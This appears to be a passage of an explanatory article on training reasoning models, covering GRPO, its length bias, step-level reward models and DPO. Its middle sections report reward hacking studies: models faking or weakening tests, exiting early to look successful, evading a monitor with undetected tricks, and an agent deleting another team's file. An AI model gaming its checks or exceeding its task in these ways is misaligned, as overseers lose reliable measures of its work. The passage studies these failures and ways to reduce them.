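$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

The subtraction and division make the update the same whether a wrong answer scores 0 or −1. The argument about baselines requires a baseline that doesn't depend on the attempt being scored. The group average depends on it slightly, but Liu and colleagues point out that this only rescales the update.

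*DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a reward model instead of a checker. A 7-billion-weight model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH problems.

The full GRPO formula limits how far training moves the model in two ways. The first is clipping. Training often takes several small steps on one batch of attempts, and clipping stops rewarding changes to a token's probability once it has moved too far, commonly by 20%. *DAPO* points out that this holds back rare tokens, because a token with a probability of 0.01 gets no further push after reaching 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise freely. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28%, which helped keep the model's attempts varied. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a fixed earlier copy of the model, called the KL penalty after the measure of distance it uses.

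### The pens again

In the pens example, a checker gives 1 to Traces A and B and 0 to C and D. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B each get an advantage of +1, and C and D each get −1.

| Trace | Working | Reward | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12/3 = 4, 4×2 = 8 | 1 | +1 | Every token becomes more likely |
| B | 12−3 = 9, 9−1 = 8 | 1 | +1 | Every token becomes more likely |
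| C | 12/3 = 4, 4×2 = 6 | 0 | −1 | Every token becomes less likely |
| D | 12×2 = 24 | 0 | −1 | Every token becomes less likely |

Training reinforces the pointless subtraction in Trace B as much as the sound method in Trace A. Trace C's score makes the model less likely to write "12/3 = 4", although that step is correct.

In this group, Trace A makes up for the injustice to C. The two traces are identical up to the last number of the working, and their advantages are opposite, so the pushes on the shared part cancel. What remains is a push towards 8 and away from 6 at the point where C went wrong. This is how a crude score can find the faulty step without anyone pointing to it. It takes many attempts, though, and real traces rarely share their wording so neatly. (Step scores try to supply the missing information directly.)

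Without Trace A, nothing protects C. Suppose the group is B, C and two copies of D. The average reward is now 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so B's advantage is +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. The only trace that training reinforces is the senseless one, and it gets a bigger push than before because success was rarer. In general, if a share *p* of the group is right, the advantage of a right attempt is:

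$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

When only one of 16 answers is right, it gets +3.87, nearly four times as much as each right answer in an evenly split group. Training therefore reinforces right answers most strongly on hard questions, where a larger share of them can be flukes, as in rejection sampling.

Over many questions, luck should even out. Trace B's method fails for fifteen pens, so the model will lose points for using it there. But this discourages only methods that usually fail, not bad reasoning that reliably ends in the right answer.

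### Groups with nothing to compare

If the attempts in a group are all right or all wrong, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question in that round. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Training on a group with two copies of A and two of B doesn't change how likely B is, so once the model always gets the answer right, the checker no longer corrects a bad method.

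With 16 attempts, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is 1 − *p*^16 − (1 − *p*)^16, where *p* is the model's chance of solving the problem. It is almost 100% for *p* = 0.5 and 81% for *p* = 0.9, but only 15% for *p* = 0.99 or *p* = 0.01. As the model improves during training, more of its questions stop being useful, and *DAPO* reports a steady rise in all-right groups. Its remedy, "dynamic sampling", discards uniform groups and draws new questions until the batch is full of mixed ones. This produced the largest gain of the changes tested, raising the AIME score from 42% to 50%. *DAPO* added its changes one after another, so the eight-point gain is the effect of adding dynamic sampling to the others.

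If a model can never solve a problem, sampling more attempts doesn't help. Liu and colleagues therefore tested starting models by checking whether at least one of eight attempts at a question was right, and all the models they tried did well enough for training to begin.

The small rules on format and length can break a tie. Suppose all four attempts are right, but one loses 0.01 for its length. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation magnifies this difference, so the advantages are +0.58 for the other three attempts and −1.73 for the penalized one. They would be the same if that attempt had been wrong.

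### Why wrong answers get longer

The original GRPO formula contains another division. Leaving out the two brakes, the update is the average, over the group, of one term for each attempt:

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t})$$

Dividing by |*o_i*| averages over the tokens of each attempt, so all attempts count equally, whatever their length. If two wrong attempts both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a push of −0.01 in an attempt with 100 tokens, but only −0.001 in one with 1,000. Training therefore suppresses short wrong answers more strongly than long ones, and the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers, training favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger positive push.

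Liu and colleagues described this bias in March 2025. They argue that it may partly explain why R1-Zero's attempts grew longer during training, which DeepSeek interpreted as the model learning to solve problems with more thinking time. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each attempt as a unit and doesn't show how the program averages over tokens, so the paper alone isn't enough to tell whether the bias contributed. The bias was widespread. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source programs that train with PPO and found that all five divided by length anyway. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from earlier stages of training, where every text has the same length and the division does no harm.

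Their fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the attempt's own length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, because doing so gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves. Under GRPO, a question with one success in 16 attempts gets 48% as much total push as one with eight successes, and under Dr. GRPO it gets 23% as much.

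They compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Attempts grew longer under both methods as the rewards rose, so the bias doesn't explain all of the growth. Under GRPO, attempts kept getting longer after the rewards had levelled off. Dr. GRPO stopped this and made wrong answers much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same.

*DAPO* describes the same problem, but starts from the observation that very long attempts often contained gibberish and repetition that training failed to suppress. Its fix averages over all the tokens in the group, so each token counts the same whichever attempt it belongs to. On its own, this raised the AIME score by only one point, but *DAPO* reports that it made training more stable.

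| | GRPO (2024) | Dr. GRPO (2025) | DAPO (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the token terms by | Length of the attempt | A constant | Total length of the group |
| Divides by the standard deviation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Groups with equal rewards | Stay in the batch, no effect | Stay in the batch, no effect | Replaced by mixed groups |
| KL penalty | Yes | No | No |

*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) tested whether length bias had distorted one other finding about this kind of training. It compared training on right attempts only with training on wrong attempts only, then repeated the comparison with Liu and colleagues' corrected formula and found the same trends.

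Published recipes since then mostly build on DAPO. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long outputs, uses DAPO's dynamic sampling and equal weight per token and leaves out the KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses DAPO's formula with correctness as the only reward. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also starts from DAPO and works on getting more out of difficult questions. Ahmadi and colleagues still used the original version in 2026, with the per-attempt average and the KL penalty. Lambert thinks that many of these algorithms can be tuned to suit a given task, and that the data matters more than the choice between them.

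### Fooling the checker

A checker can apply its rule perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, for example, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, on a game where the player combines given integers, using each once, to reach a target. The prompt contains code for a solution, with a gap for the expression, and code for a test that checks the rules and the result. The model has to return both with the gap filled in, and it gets the full reward if its solution passes the test it returned.

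The model can therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the line that requires each number to appear only once, or swapping in an easier puzzle and solving that. The researchers had fine-tuned the model beforehand so that it already cheated on 4.7% of attempts, which made it easier for the model to find these tricks during training. After ordinary GRPO training, it used an always-passing test in most of its attempts. In two of three runs, its ability to solve the puzzles without cheating fell far below its starting level.

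This happens because an attempt with a fake test always earns the full reward, while an honest attempt sometimes fails. In a mixed group, the formula therefore tends to give the attempt with the fake test a positive advantage. Training then makes every token of that attempt more likely, including any reasoning that led up to the fake test.

Commercial training has the same weakness. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses in production. One trick was to end the program early with exit code 0, the signal for success, so that the tests appeared to have passed. The model learned to cheat on the tasks and also began to behave badly in other settings, for example by cooperating with malicious actors.

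These cases weaken a common argument for dropping the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues leave it out because it serves to keep a model close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and a rule-based checker has no such limits. That is true of a checker that compares integers, but the rule-based checker in the numbers game fails as soon as the model moves towards outputs that its designers didn't expect. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes replacing the KL penalty with a method that steers training towards regions where the reward is more accurate, and covers both checkers and reward models.

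### Penalising cheats, or confining them

One remedy is to add a monitor, a program that flags cheating, and take points away from flagged attempts. Ward and colleagues tried this with a monitor that caught every fake test but neither of the other tricks. The model stopped faking tests altogether, so the monitor would have shown a cheating rate of zero. But the model had begun deleting the rule about using each number once, which it did in about 26% of attempts. Larger and smaller penalties gave similar results.

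Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward alone and changes which weights learn from it. It works as follows:

1. The researchers freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons, called "retain" and "forget".
2. The model attempts the task with both sets switched on.
3. If the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the forget set, at double strength. Otherwise it updates both.
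4. In between, the model practises a separate coding task where cheating is impossible, with only the retain set switched on.
5. After training, the researchers delete the forget set.

During training, the model faked tests in up to 38% of attempts. After the deletion, cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero. In a version of the game that doesn't allow cheating, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. This was about as good as the best of the other methods. Routing the updates clearly mattered, because when the researchers updated both sets on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

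The undetected tricks disappeared as well, even though nothing stopped them from updating the retain set. Ward and colleagues explain this by the group comparison. When a model already gets full marks with fake tests, an attempt that uses another trick scores the same as the rest of its group and so has no advantage. The undetected tricks therefore never became common in the first place. A penalty removes the fake tests, so the model can then gain from using other tricks.

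This can't be the whole explanation, because in some toy tasks with a tiny model, undetected cheating occurred throughout training and still mostly vanished with the forget set. In one task, the model answered simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earned a bonus for using words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor missed only "indeed". With a penalty, the model learned to say "indeed" all the time, but with GRAFT it mostly stopped using any of the words. Ward and colleagues suggest two further mechanisms but say their evidence for them is limited.

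They also tried a version for supervised fine-tuning on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Half of the training examples contained cheating, and they labelled a fifth of those as cheating. When a prompt then told the trained model to cheat on 99 computer tasks, it never did, while a model trained only on honest examples cheated on about 30% of them. This tests how thoroughly the training removed the habit, though the researchers note that ignoring an instruction isn't always desirable. Without the prompt, nearly all the methods had low cheating rates, and GRAFT had no clear lead. Each method had only one training run.

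The evidence so far comes from narrow conditions. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) worked in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, with one co-author from Anthropic. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a summary on Anthropic's research blog, they say that the experiments cover only small models and simple monitors. The reinforcement learning tasks were all single exchanges, without the long series of actions that give an agent the most room to cheat. The monitors followed fixed rules with blind spots that the researchers had chosen, whereas a real developer would probably use a language model. The team also picked tasks in which penalties were known to backfire, and didn't measure how often that happens in practice.

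GRAFT has drawbacks, too. It often did worse than a penalty on the task itself, partly because some of what the model learns about the real task ends up in the forget set and is deleted with it. If the model cheats on every attempt during training, there are no honest attempts to reinforce. Deleting the forget set may also fail to remove undetected tricks that have little in common with the detected ones.

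Finished models now differ widely in how often they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios, five times per variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The scenarios include overstepping boundaries as well as fooling a scorer. In one, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. These tests measure behaviour after training, so they can't separate the effect of better checkers from that of penalties or later corrections.

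## Scoring each step of the reasoning

Step scores grade a reasoning trace one part at a time. They have worked well for picking the best of many finished attempts, but the evidence for using them as a training reward is weaker and comes mostly from small models. DeepSeek tried them while developing R1 and gave them up.

### Where a step ends and who marks it

A step is usually a line of text. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned their model to start each step on a new line, solely so that a program could split its solutions into steps.

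People then mark the steps. For the DeepMind study *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every step after it counted as incorrect.

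Lightman and colleagues used three labels. A positive step is correct and reasonable and moves towards the solution, a neutral one is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, and any other step is negative. The labellers knew the right final answer but didn't see a reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one method. Before starting, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions.

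Labelling rules differ in how they treat the steps after a mistake. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) generates chains of formal logic and labels each step by whether it is valid given the steps before it. A step that correctly builds on an earlier mistake can pass under this rule but fails under the DeepMind rule.

The labels train a scorer, usually called a process reward model. This is a language model that reads the problem and the trace and predicts the label after each step. Write *y_k* for the label of step *k* (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and *r_k* for the predicted probability that the step is correct. For a trace with *K* steps, training makes this quantity small:

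$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[\, y_k \log r_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-r_k) \,\right]$$

To compare whole traces, developers have to combine each trace's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the scorer's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps scored 0.95 each give a product of 0.60, and twenty give 0.36, so multiplying slightly penalizes longer solutions. Using the lowest step score instead worked almost as well.

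### Right answers with wrong steps

Uesato and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion weights on the school maths problems of GSM8K. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a trace with a right final answer contained at least one wrong step, as in Trace B. The second measure is called the trace error rate.

They compared a model that had copied human-written solutions with one that had learned from its own right answers, as in STaR. The two did about equally well on final answers, with 22.3% wrong for the copying model and 23.5% for the other, but their trace error rates were 11.4% and 19.8%. In one trace about face masks, the second model correctly multiplied six masks by two days but explained that there are "2 days in a day". The trace error rates are rough, since the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to agree on a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

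The team then trained a step scorer on 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions and used it in two ways:

- **Picking among attempts.** The copying model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the scorer helped choose one. Compared with a majority vote, this cut wrong final answers from 22.3% to 14.1% and trace errors from 11.4% to 3.5%.
- **Training the model.** The model proposed 96 versions of each step, the scorer chose the best, and the model continued from there. The team fine-tuned the model on the resulting traces and repeated the process. With the scorer also choosing among the finished solutions, wrong final answers fell a little further, to 12.9%, and trace errors were 3.8%.

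So most of the gain came from choosing among attempts. When the trained model made only one attempt at each problem, it was wrong 34.4% of the time. Training on right final answers alone gave nearly the same error rate, 35.0%.

A scorer trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right did about as well as the step scorer, and better in the single-answer test (31.2% wrong). Its predictions agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside maths, where bad reasoning can contribute more to a highly rated result.

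### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues worked with GPT-4, harder problems from the MATH collection and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To make the labels more informative, they mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current scorer. Only 14.2% of the solutions end in the right answer, yet 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct, so a checker that gives 0 to every wrong attempt gives no credit for many correct steps.

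GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a scorer picked one solution per problem. The scorer that rated each step picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. It clearly beat a scorer trained on final answers, which was only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 attempts at each, the step scorer got 72.9% right, the final-answer scorer 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

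The two scorers had been trained on different solutions, so the team ran a more controlled comparison with much smaller models, using the large step scorer in place of human labellers. Training on step labels gave better results than training on whole-solution labels at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels also worked better when they came from the large scorer than when a program compared final answers, because the large scorer could reject solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

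The scorer still missed some mistakes. In one probability problem, it accepted a solution that counted five ways for two people to swap balls of the same colour, when there are ten.

The team deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, although this experiment is often cited as evidence for rewarding each step. A scorer that picks among finished attempts can only choose from what the model already writes. When the scorer is used in training, the model can also learn to write whatever the scorer overrates.

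Both teams also saw a safety case for step scores, since they reward reasoning that people have approved instead of whatever produces a good result. (Grading traces may also make them less candid.)

### Labels from finishing the trace many times

Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, a study with co-authors from DeepSeek, replaced them with a calculation that needs only the right final answer:

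1. Cut a solution off after the step in question.
2. Have a model, the "completer", finish it *N* times.
3. Compare each final answer *a_j* with the known answer *a\**.
4. Label the step using the results.

The "hard" label is 1 if any completion is right and 0 otherwise. The "soft" label is the share that are right:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

These labels measure the completer's chance of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. Trace D starts with 12×2 = 24, treating £2 as the price of one pen. A completer that uses the correct price can still divide by three and get £8, so the step gets a good label. Trace B's pointless 12−3 = 9 could also get a good label if the completer ignores it and starts again. On a hard problem, a correct step can get a bad label because the completer can't finish from there. *Enhancing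 Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, likewise warns that a logically correct step may not raise the chance of a right answer.

By contrast, correctness labels assess only the steps already written and don't indicate how the rest of the reasoning is likely to go, as *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) points out.

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels with four completions matched their own labels 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more completions, because each one gives a bad step another chance to lead to a right answer. If a completer recovers from a bad step 10% of the time, the chance of at least one right answer is 34% with four completions and 57% with eight. The soft label avoids this problem because extra completions only make the estimate more precise. The team still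 trained its scorer on hard labels, with eight completions per step, because they were simpler to use and the choice of label made little difference to the results.

Math-Shepherd also used its scorer as a reward, which Lightman's team did not do. PPO with a reward at the end of each step raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with a scorer trained on final answers reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Scoring each step therefore gave this small model an advantage of about two points over scoring final answers. Math-Shepherd didn't compare step scores with a plain answer checker as the PPO reward.

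After this training, picking solutions with the step scorer alone did worse than a majority vote on 500 MATH problems (41.1% against 42.3%), although before the training it had done better than the vote. Wang and colleagues think the scorer was no longer good enough to judge the improved model.

Researchers still make labels this way. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses completions to label the steps of a model that writes software tests. When the researchers checked 450 labels by hand, they corrected 46, about 10%.

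### The pens with step scores

Many developers would rather add step scores to the answer reward than replace it. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used this formula, where λ sets the weight of the steps:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{steps}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

*R*_steps is the share of steps that are correct. Suppose a careful judge marks the pen traces. Trace A gets 1, B gets 0 because neither subtraction makes sense, C gets 0.5 and D gets 0. With equal weights, GRPO's group comparison gives:

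| Trace | Answer reward | Share of sound steps | Equal mix | Advantage from answer alone | Advantage from mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound, right | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1.5 |
| B: senseless, right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 | +0.2 |
| C: one slip, wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.5 |
| D: misread, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.2 |

Trace B loses most of its unearned credit, but training still makes it slightly more likely because its reward of 0.5 is just above the group average of 0.44. Its advantage is negative only if the steps have more than 4/7 of the weight. This assumes the judge checks more than the arithmetic, since every sum in Trace B is correct.

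The mix still produces one number for the whole attempt, so training discourages C's correct first step along with its mistake. To avoid this, a developer can attach each step's score to the end of that step, which is how Pan and colleagues formally define a step-level reward. Training can then treat "12/3 = 4" and "4×2 = 6" differently.

### Why DeepSeek gave them up

The *DeepSeek-R1* paper lists step scoring among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is difficult, because models may label steps poorly and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, a learned scorer "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the process. DeepSeek found that step scores were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but that their benefit in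 large-scale reinforcement learning didn't justify the extra computing. The paper adds that this failure doesn't prove the method can't work.

R1 has 671 billion weights, and DeepSeek gives no figures for this experiment, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to working.

Defining a step remains a problem. *PRISM* (2026), which uses step scores to improve answers after training, lists as a limitation its assumption that reasoning divides into meaningful steps. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses written criteria to extend step labels beyond maths. A good step has to be correct, easy to verify, appropriate in context and reasonable to try, even if it leads nowhere. A step that takes a lot of work to verify counts as bad, so these criteria can penalise a correct step for being difficult.

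Researchers have made more progress on labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model check each step several times independently and combines the verdicts, so it needs neither human labels nor known answers. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trains scorers that write out their own reasoning before judging a step, and finds they do better on hard problems. But their scores tend to cluster near the extremes, and after marking one step wrong they are more likely to mark later steps wrong.

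Overall agreement with people can make step labels look more reliable than they are. *PRO-Step* (2026) scores the steps of a model that searches for information. Its labels, which came from the 32-billion-weight QwQ-32B, matched a human check 84% of the time. A separate check with a stronger model measured agreement for each type of step using kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning. Pure reasoning steps made up just 10% of that check, so their figure is uncertain, but they matter most for a reasoning trace.

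### Making step scores harder to exploit

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, respond to the objection about reward hacking by attributing it mainly to how reinforcement learning adds up step scores. The standard method credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Suppose three planning steps score 0.8 each and a flawed calculation after them scores −0.5. The first planning step gets credit of 1.9 and the calculation gets −0.5, so training encourages planning and discourages calculating. In their experiments, models learned to write plans without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost at once.

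Their fix credits each step with the lowest score from that point on, and gives no credit to steps after the worst one:

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

Here *n* is the number of steps and *w* is the position of the worst step. In the example, all four steps now get −0.5. A model can no longer raise its credit by adding high-scoring steps.

The team trained a 7-billion-weight scorer on PRM800K and used it on Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. With the new rule, step scores alone matched the results of using an answer checker, with 30% as many training steps. The best model, which also used the checker on a tenth of the problems in training, averaged 53.3% over five maths tests. The checked answers helped to prevent hacking. Cheng and colleagues also saw models shrink their solutions to a single step or none. Some training runs collapsed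 because the checker accepted long, repetitive attempts as correct.

Other work supports DeepSeek's concern. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a grader partly for how closely its criticisms matched those written by people. Late in training, this process reward kept rising while the reward for correct verdicts fell, because the grader had learned to repeat the same criticism. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned step scorer can be gamed. It instead uses programs that check each step against declared rules, which works only where someone can state those rules in advance.

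Researchers also disagree about whether step scorers help today's reasoning models choose among answers, a task DeepSeek had considered the scorers' strength. Cheng and colleagues tested their scorer on ProcessBench and PRMBench, two benchmarks made for step scorers, and on 1,024 attempts per MATH problem from an ordinary 7-billion-weight model. On MATH, it picked a right answer 62.6% of the time, against 57.4% for a majority vote. But *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that outside scorers gave QwQ-32B and R1 little or no benefit, and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. Letting the model judge its own solutions helped overall but was unreliable on hard problems. On one hard problem, R1 approved 39 of its 64 solutions, but only ten of those 39 were right. Tests that have a scorer choose among answers measure only whether the chosen answer is right, so choosing Trace B doesn't lower the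 scorer's result.

### Steps, answers and mixtures on a small model

Palandye and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison of the rewards, in July 2026, though it is also the smallest. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on GSM8K using GRPO. Their step reward comes from a program rather than a learned scorer. The program compares each calculation in the trace with those in the reference solution, and deducts points if the trace is more than 50% longer than that solution.

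| Weight of steps | Weight of answer | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

Step rewards alone gave the most correct answers, ten points ahead of answer rewards alone. The comparison isn't quite even, because the step reward uses a full worked solution while the answer reward uses only a single number. The rule would also give a lower score to a correct solution that used different steps, such as multiplying twelve by two before dividing by three.

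The reasoning itself got worse with step rewards alone. On 45 questions, 22% of the traces had no logical flaws, compared with 40% with answer rewards alone and 60% with the 0.9 mix. A trace can earn rewards for correct calculations and still contradict itself between them. Traces from the model trained with step rewards alone also differed most in length from the reference solution, by about six and a half steps. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes this model's steps as sounder and its traces as closer in length to the reference, which the paper's own results contradict.

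Palandye and colleagues ran each version once, so they can't say how much of any gap between versions is chance. The dip at a step weight of 0.1, which they attribute to conflicting signals, may also be partly chance.

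## Turning human comparisons into a reward for reasoning

When a request has no known answer to check against, developers can train a reward model on people's choices between outputs. Training with this reward changes the reasoning trace even if the people see only final answers.

### From choices to scores

The classic description of this method is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine outputs for each request. Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so this produces data much faster than judging one pair at a time.

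The reward model is a language model with its last layer changed to output a single number, *r*, for a request *x* and an output *y*. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns two of these scores into a predicted preference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A score gap of 0 means a predicted preference of 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it reduces a loss of −log *P*, where *P* is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the preferred output scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

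The predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every score wouldn't change them. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by its contractors averaged 0. Comparisons also don't show that the preferred output is good. A rater comparing £6 and £24 as answers for the price of twelve pens has to pick one, even though the right answer is £8.

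OpenAI then used the score as the reward in PPO, with a KL penalty. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

### How often raters agree

When two InstructGPT contractors compared the same pair of outputs, they chose the same one 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Contractors in a second group, who had supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI also trained reward models on some contractors' judgements. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of those contractors' choices and 69.6% of other contractors' choices, so most of what they learned applied to new raters.

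A reward model could in principle agree with individual raters more than 72% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and each rater picked the majority's favourite with the same probability *p*, two raters would agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.726 when *p* is about 0.84. A reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would then match individual raters about 84% of the time.

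Some disagreement comes from missed details rather than differences in taste. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study, researchers comparing summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the pairs first, they agreed about 95% of the time, though some of them may have given way to a colleague.

The raters' instructions also affect the reward. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility, and suspected that this was why InstructGPT sometimes hedged absurdly. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The contractors also put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward measured something slightly different from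 what OpenAI said it really cared about.

### When the score depends only on the answer

InstructGPT had no separate reasoning trace. With a reasoning model, raters and a reward model that get only the final answers can't tell Trace A from Trace B.

The trace still changes. Write *z* for the trace and *y* for the final answer. The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) doesn't depend on *z*, but the model produced both texts, so the policy gradient has a term for each:

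$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ r(x,y)\,\big( \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z) \big) \Big]$$

The first term inside the round brackets makes a trace more or less likely, depending on the score of the answer that followed it. An answer checker's scores work the same way, but a reward model can also score a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose it gives 1 to the plain "£8" after Traces A and B, 0 to C's "£6", and 2 to D's "£24" because D's answer comes with a friendly explanation. GRPO's group comparison then gives A and B an advantage of 0, C −1.41 and D +1.41, so training reinforces D's misreading of the price but not the sound method.

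### Learning from pairs of whole traces

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, gives the standard formula. For one pair, with *y*⁺ as the preferred text and *y*⁻ as the rejected one, it is:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

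This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a different score. A text's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under a fixed reference copy. With β at 0.1, a common setting, for the preferred text to score 1 higher than the rejected one, training must raise the odds of the preferred text over the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000. If the preferred text has 200 tokens, raising the probability of each by about 5% is enough.

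If the compared texts include the traces, DPO trains the reasoning as well. When Trace A is preferred to Trace C, the effects of their shared tokens cancel, as they do in GRPO, and training acts only on the final mistake. Little cancels if Trace B is preferred to Trace C, so training favors B's pointless subtraction over C's correct division.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used this method for maths. Their pairs come from an answer check and not from raters, so A and B are equally good winners. They started with Llama-2-70B-Chat, a large model from Meta. In each round, the model wrote 30 solutions to every GSM8K problem, and a program paired right solutions with wrong ones, ten pairs per problem. The team trained the model on these pairs and used the new model in the next round. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and to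 81.6% after four.

Plain DPO trained on the first round's pairs reached only 61.8%, less than the 65.2% from fine-tuning on the winning solutions alone, as STaR does. DPO widens the gap in probability between the winning and losing solutions, which it can do while making both less likely, as long as the losing one falls faster. In this experiment, the winning solutions did become less likely. Fine-tuning on the winning solutions alone made the losing ones more likely too. Pang and colleagues got their 73.1% by adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the winning solution to the DPO loss.

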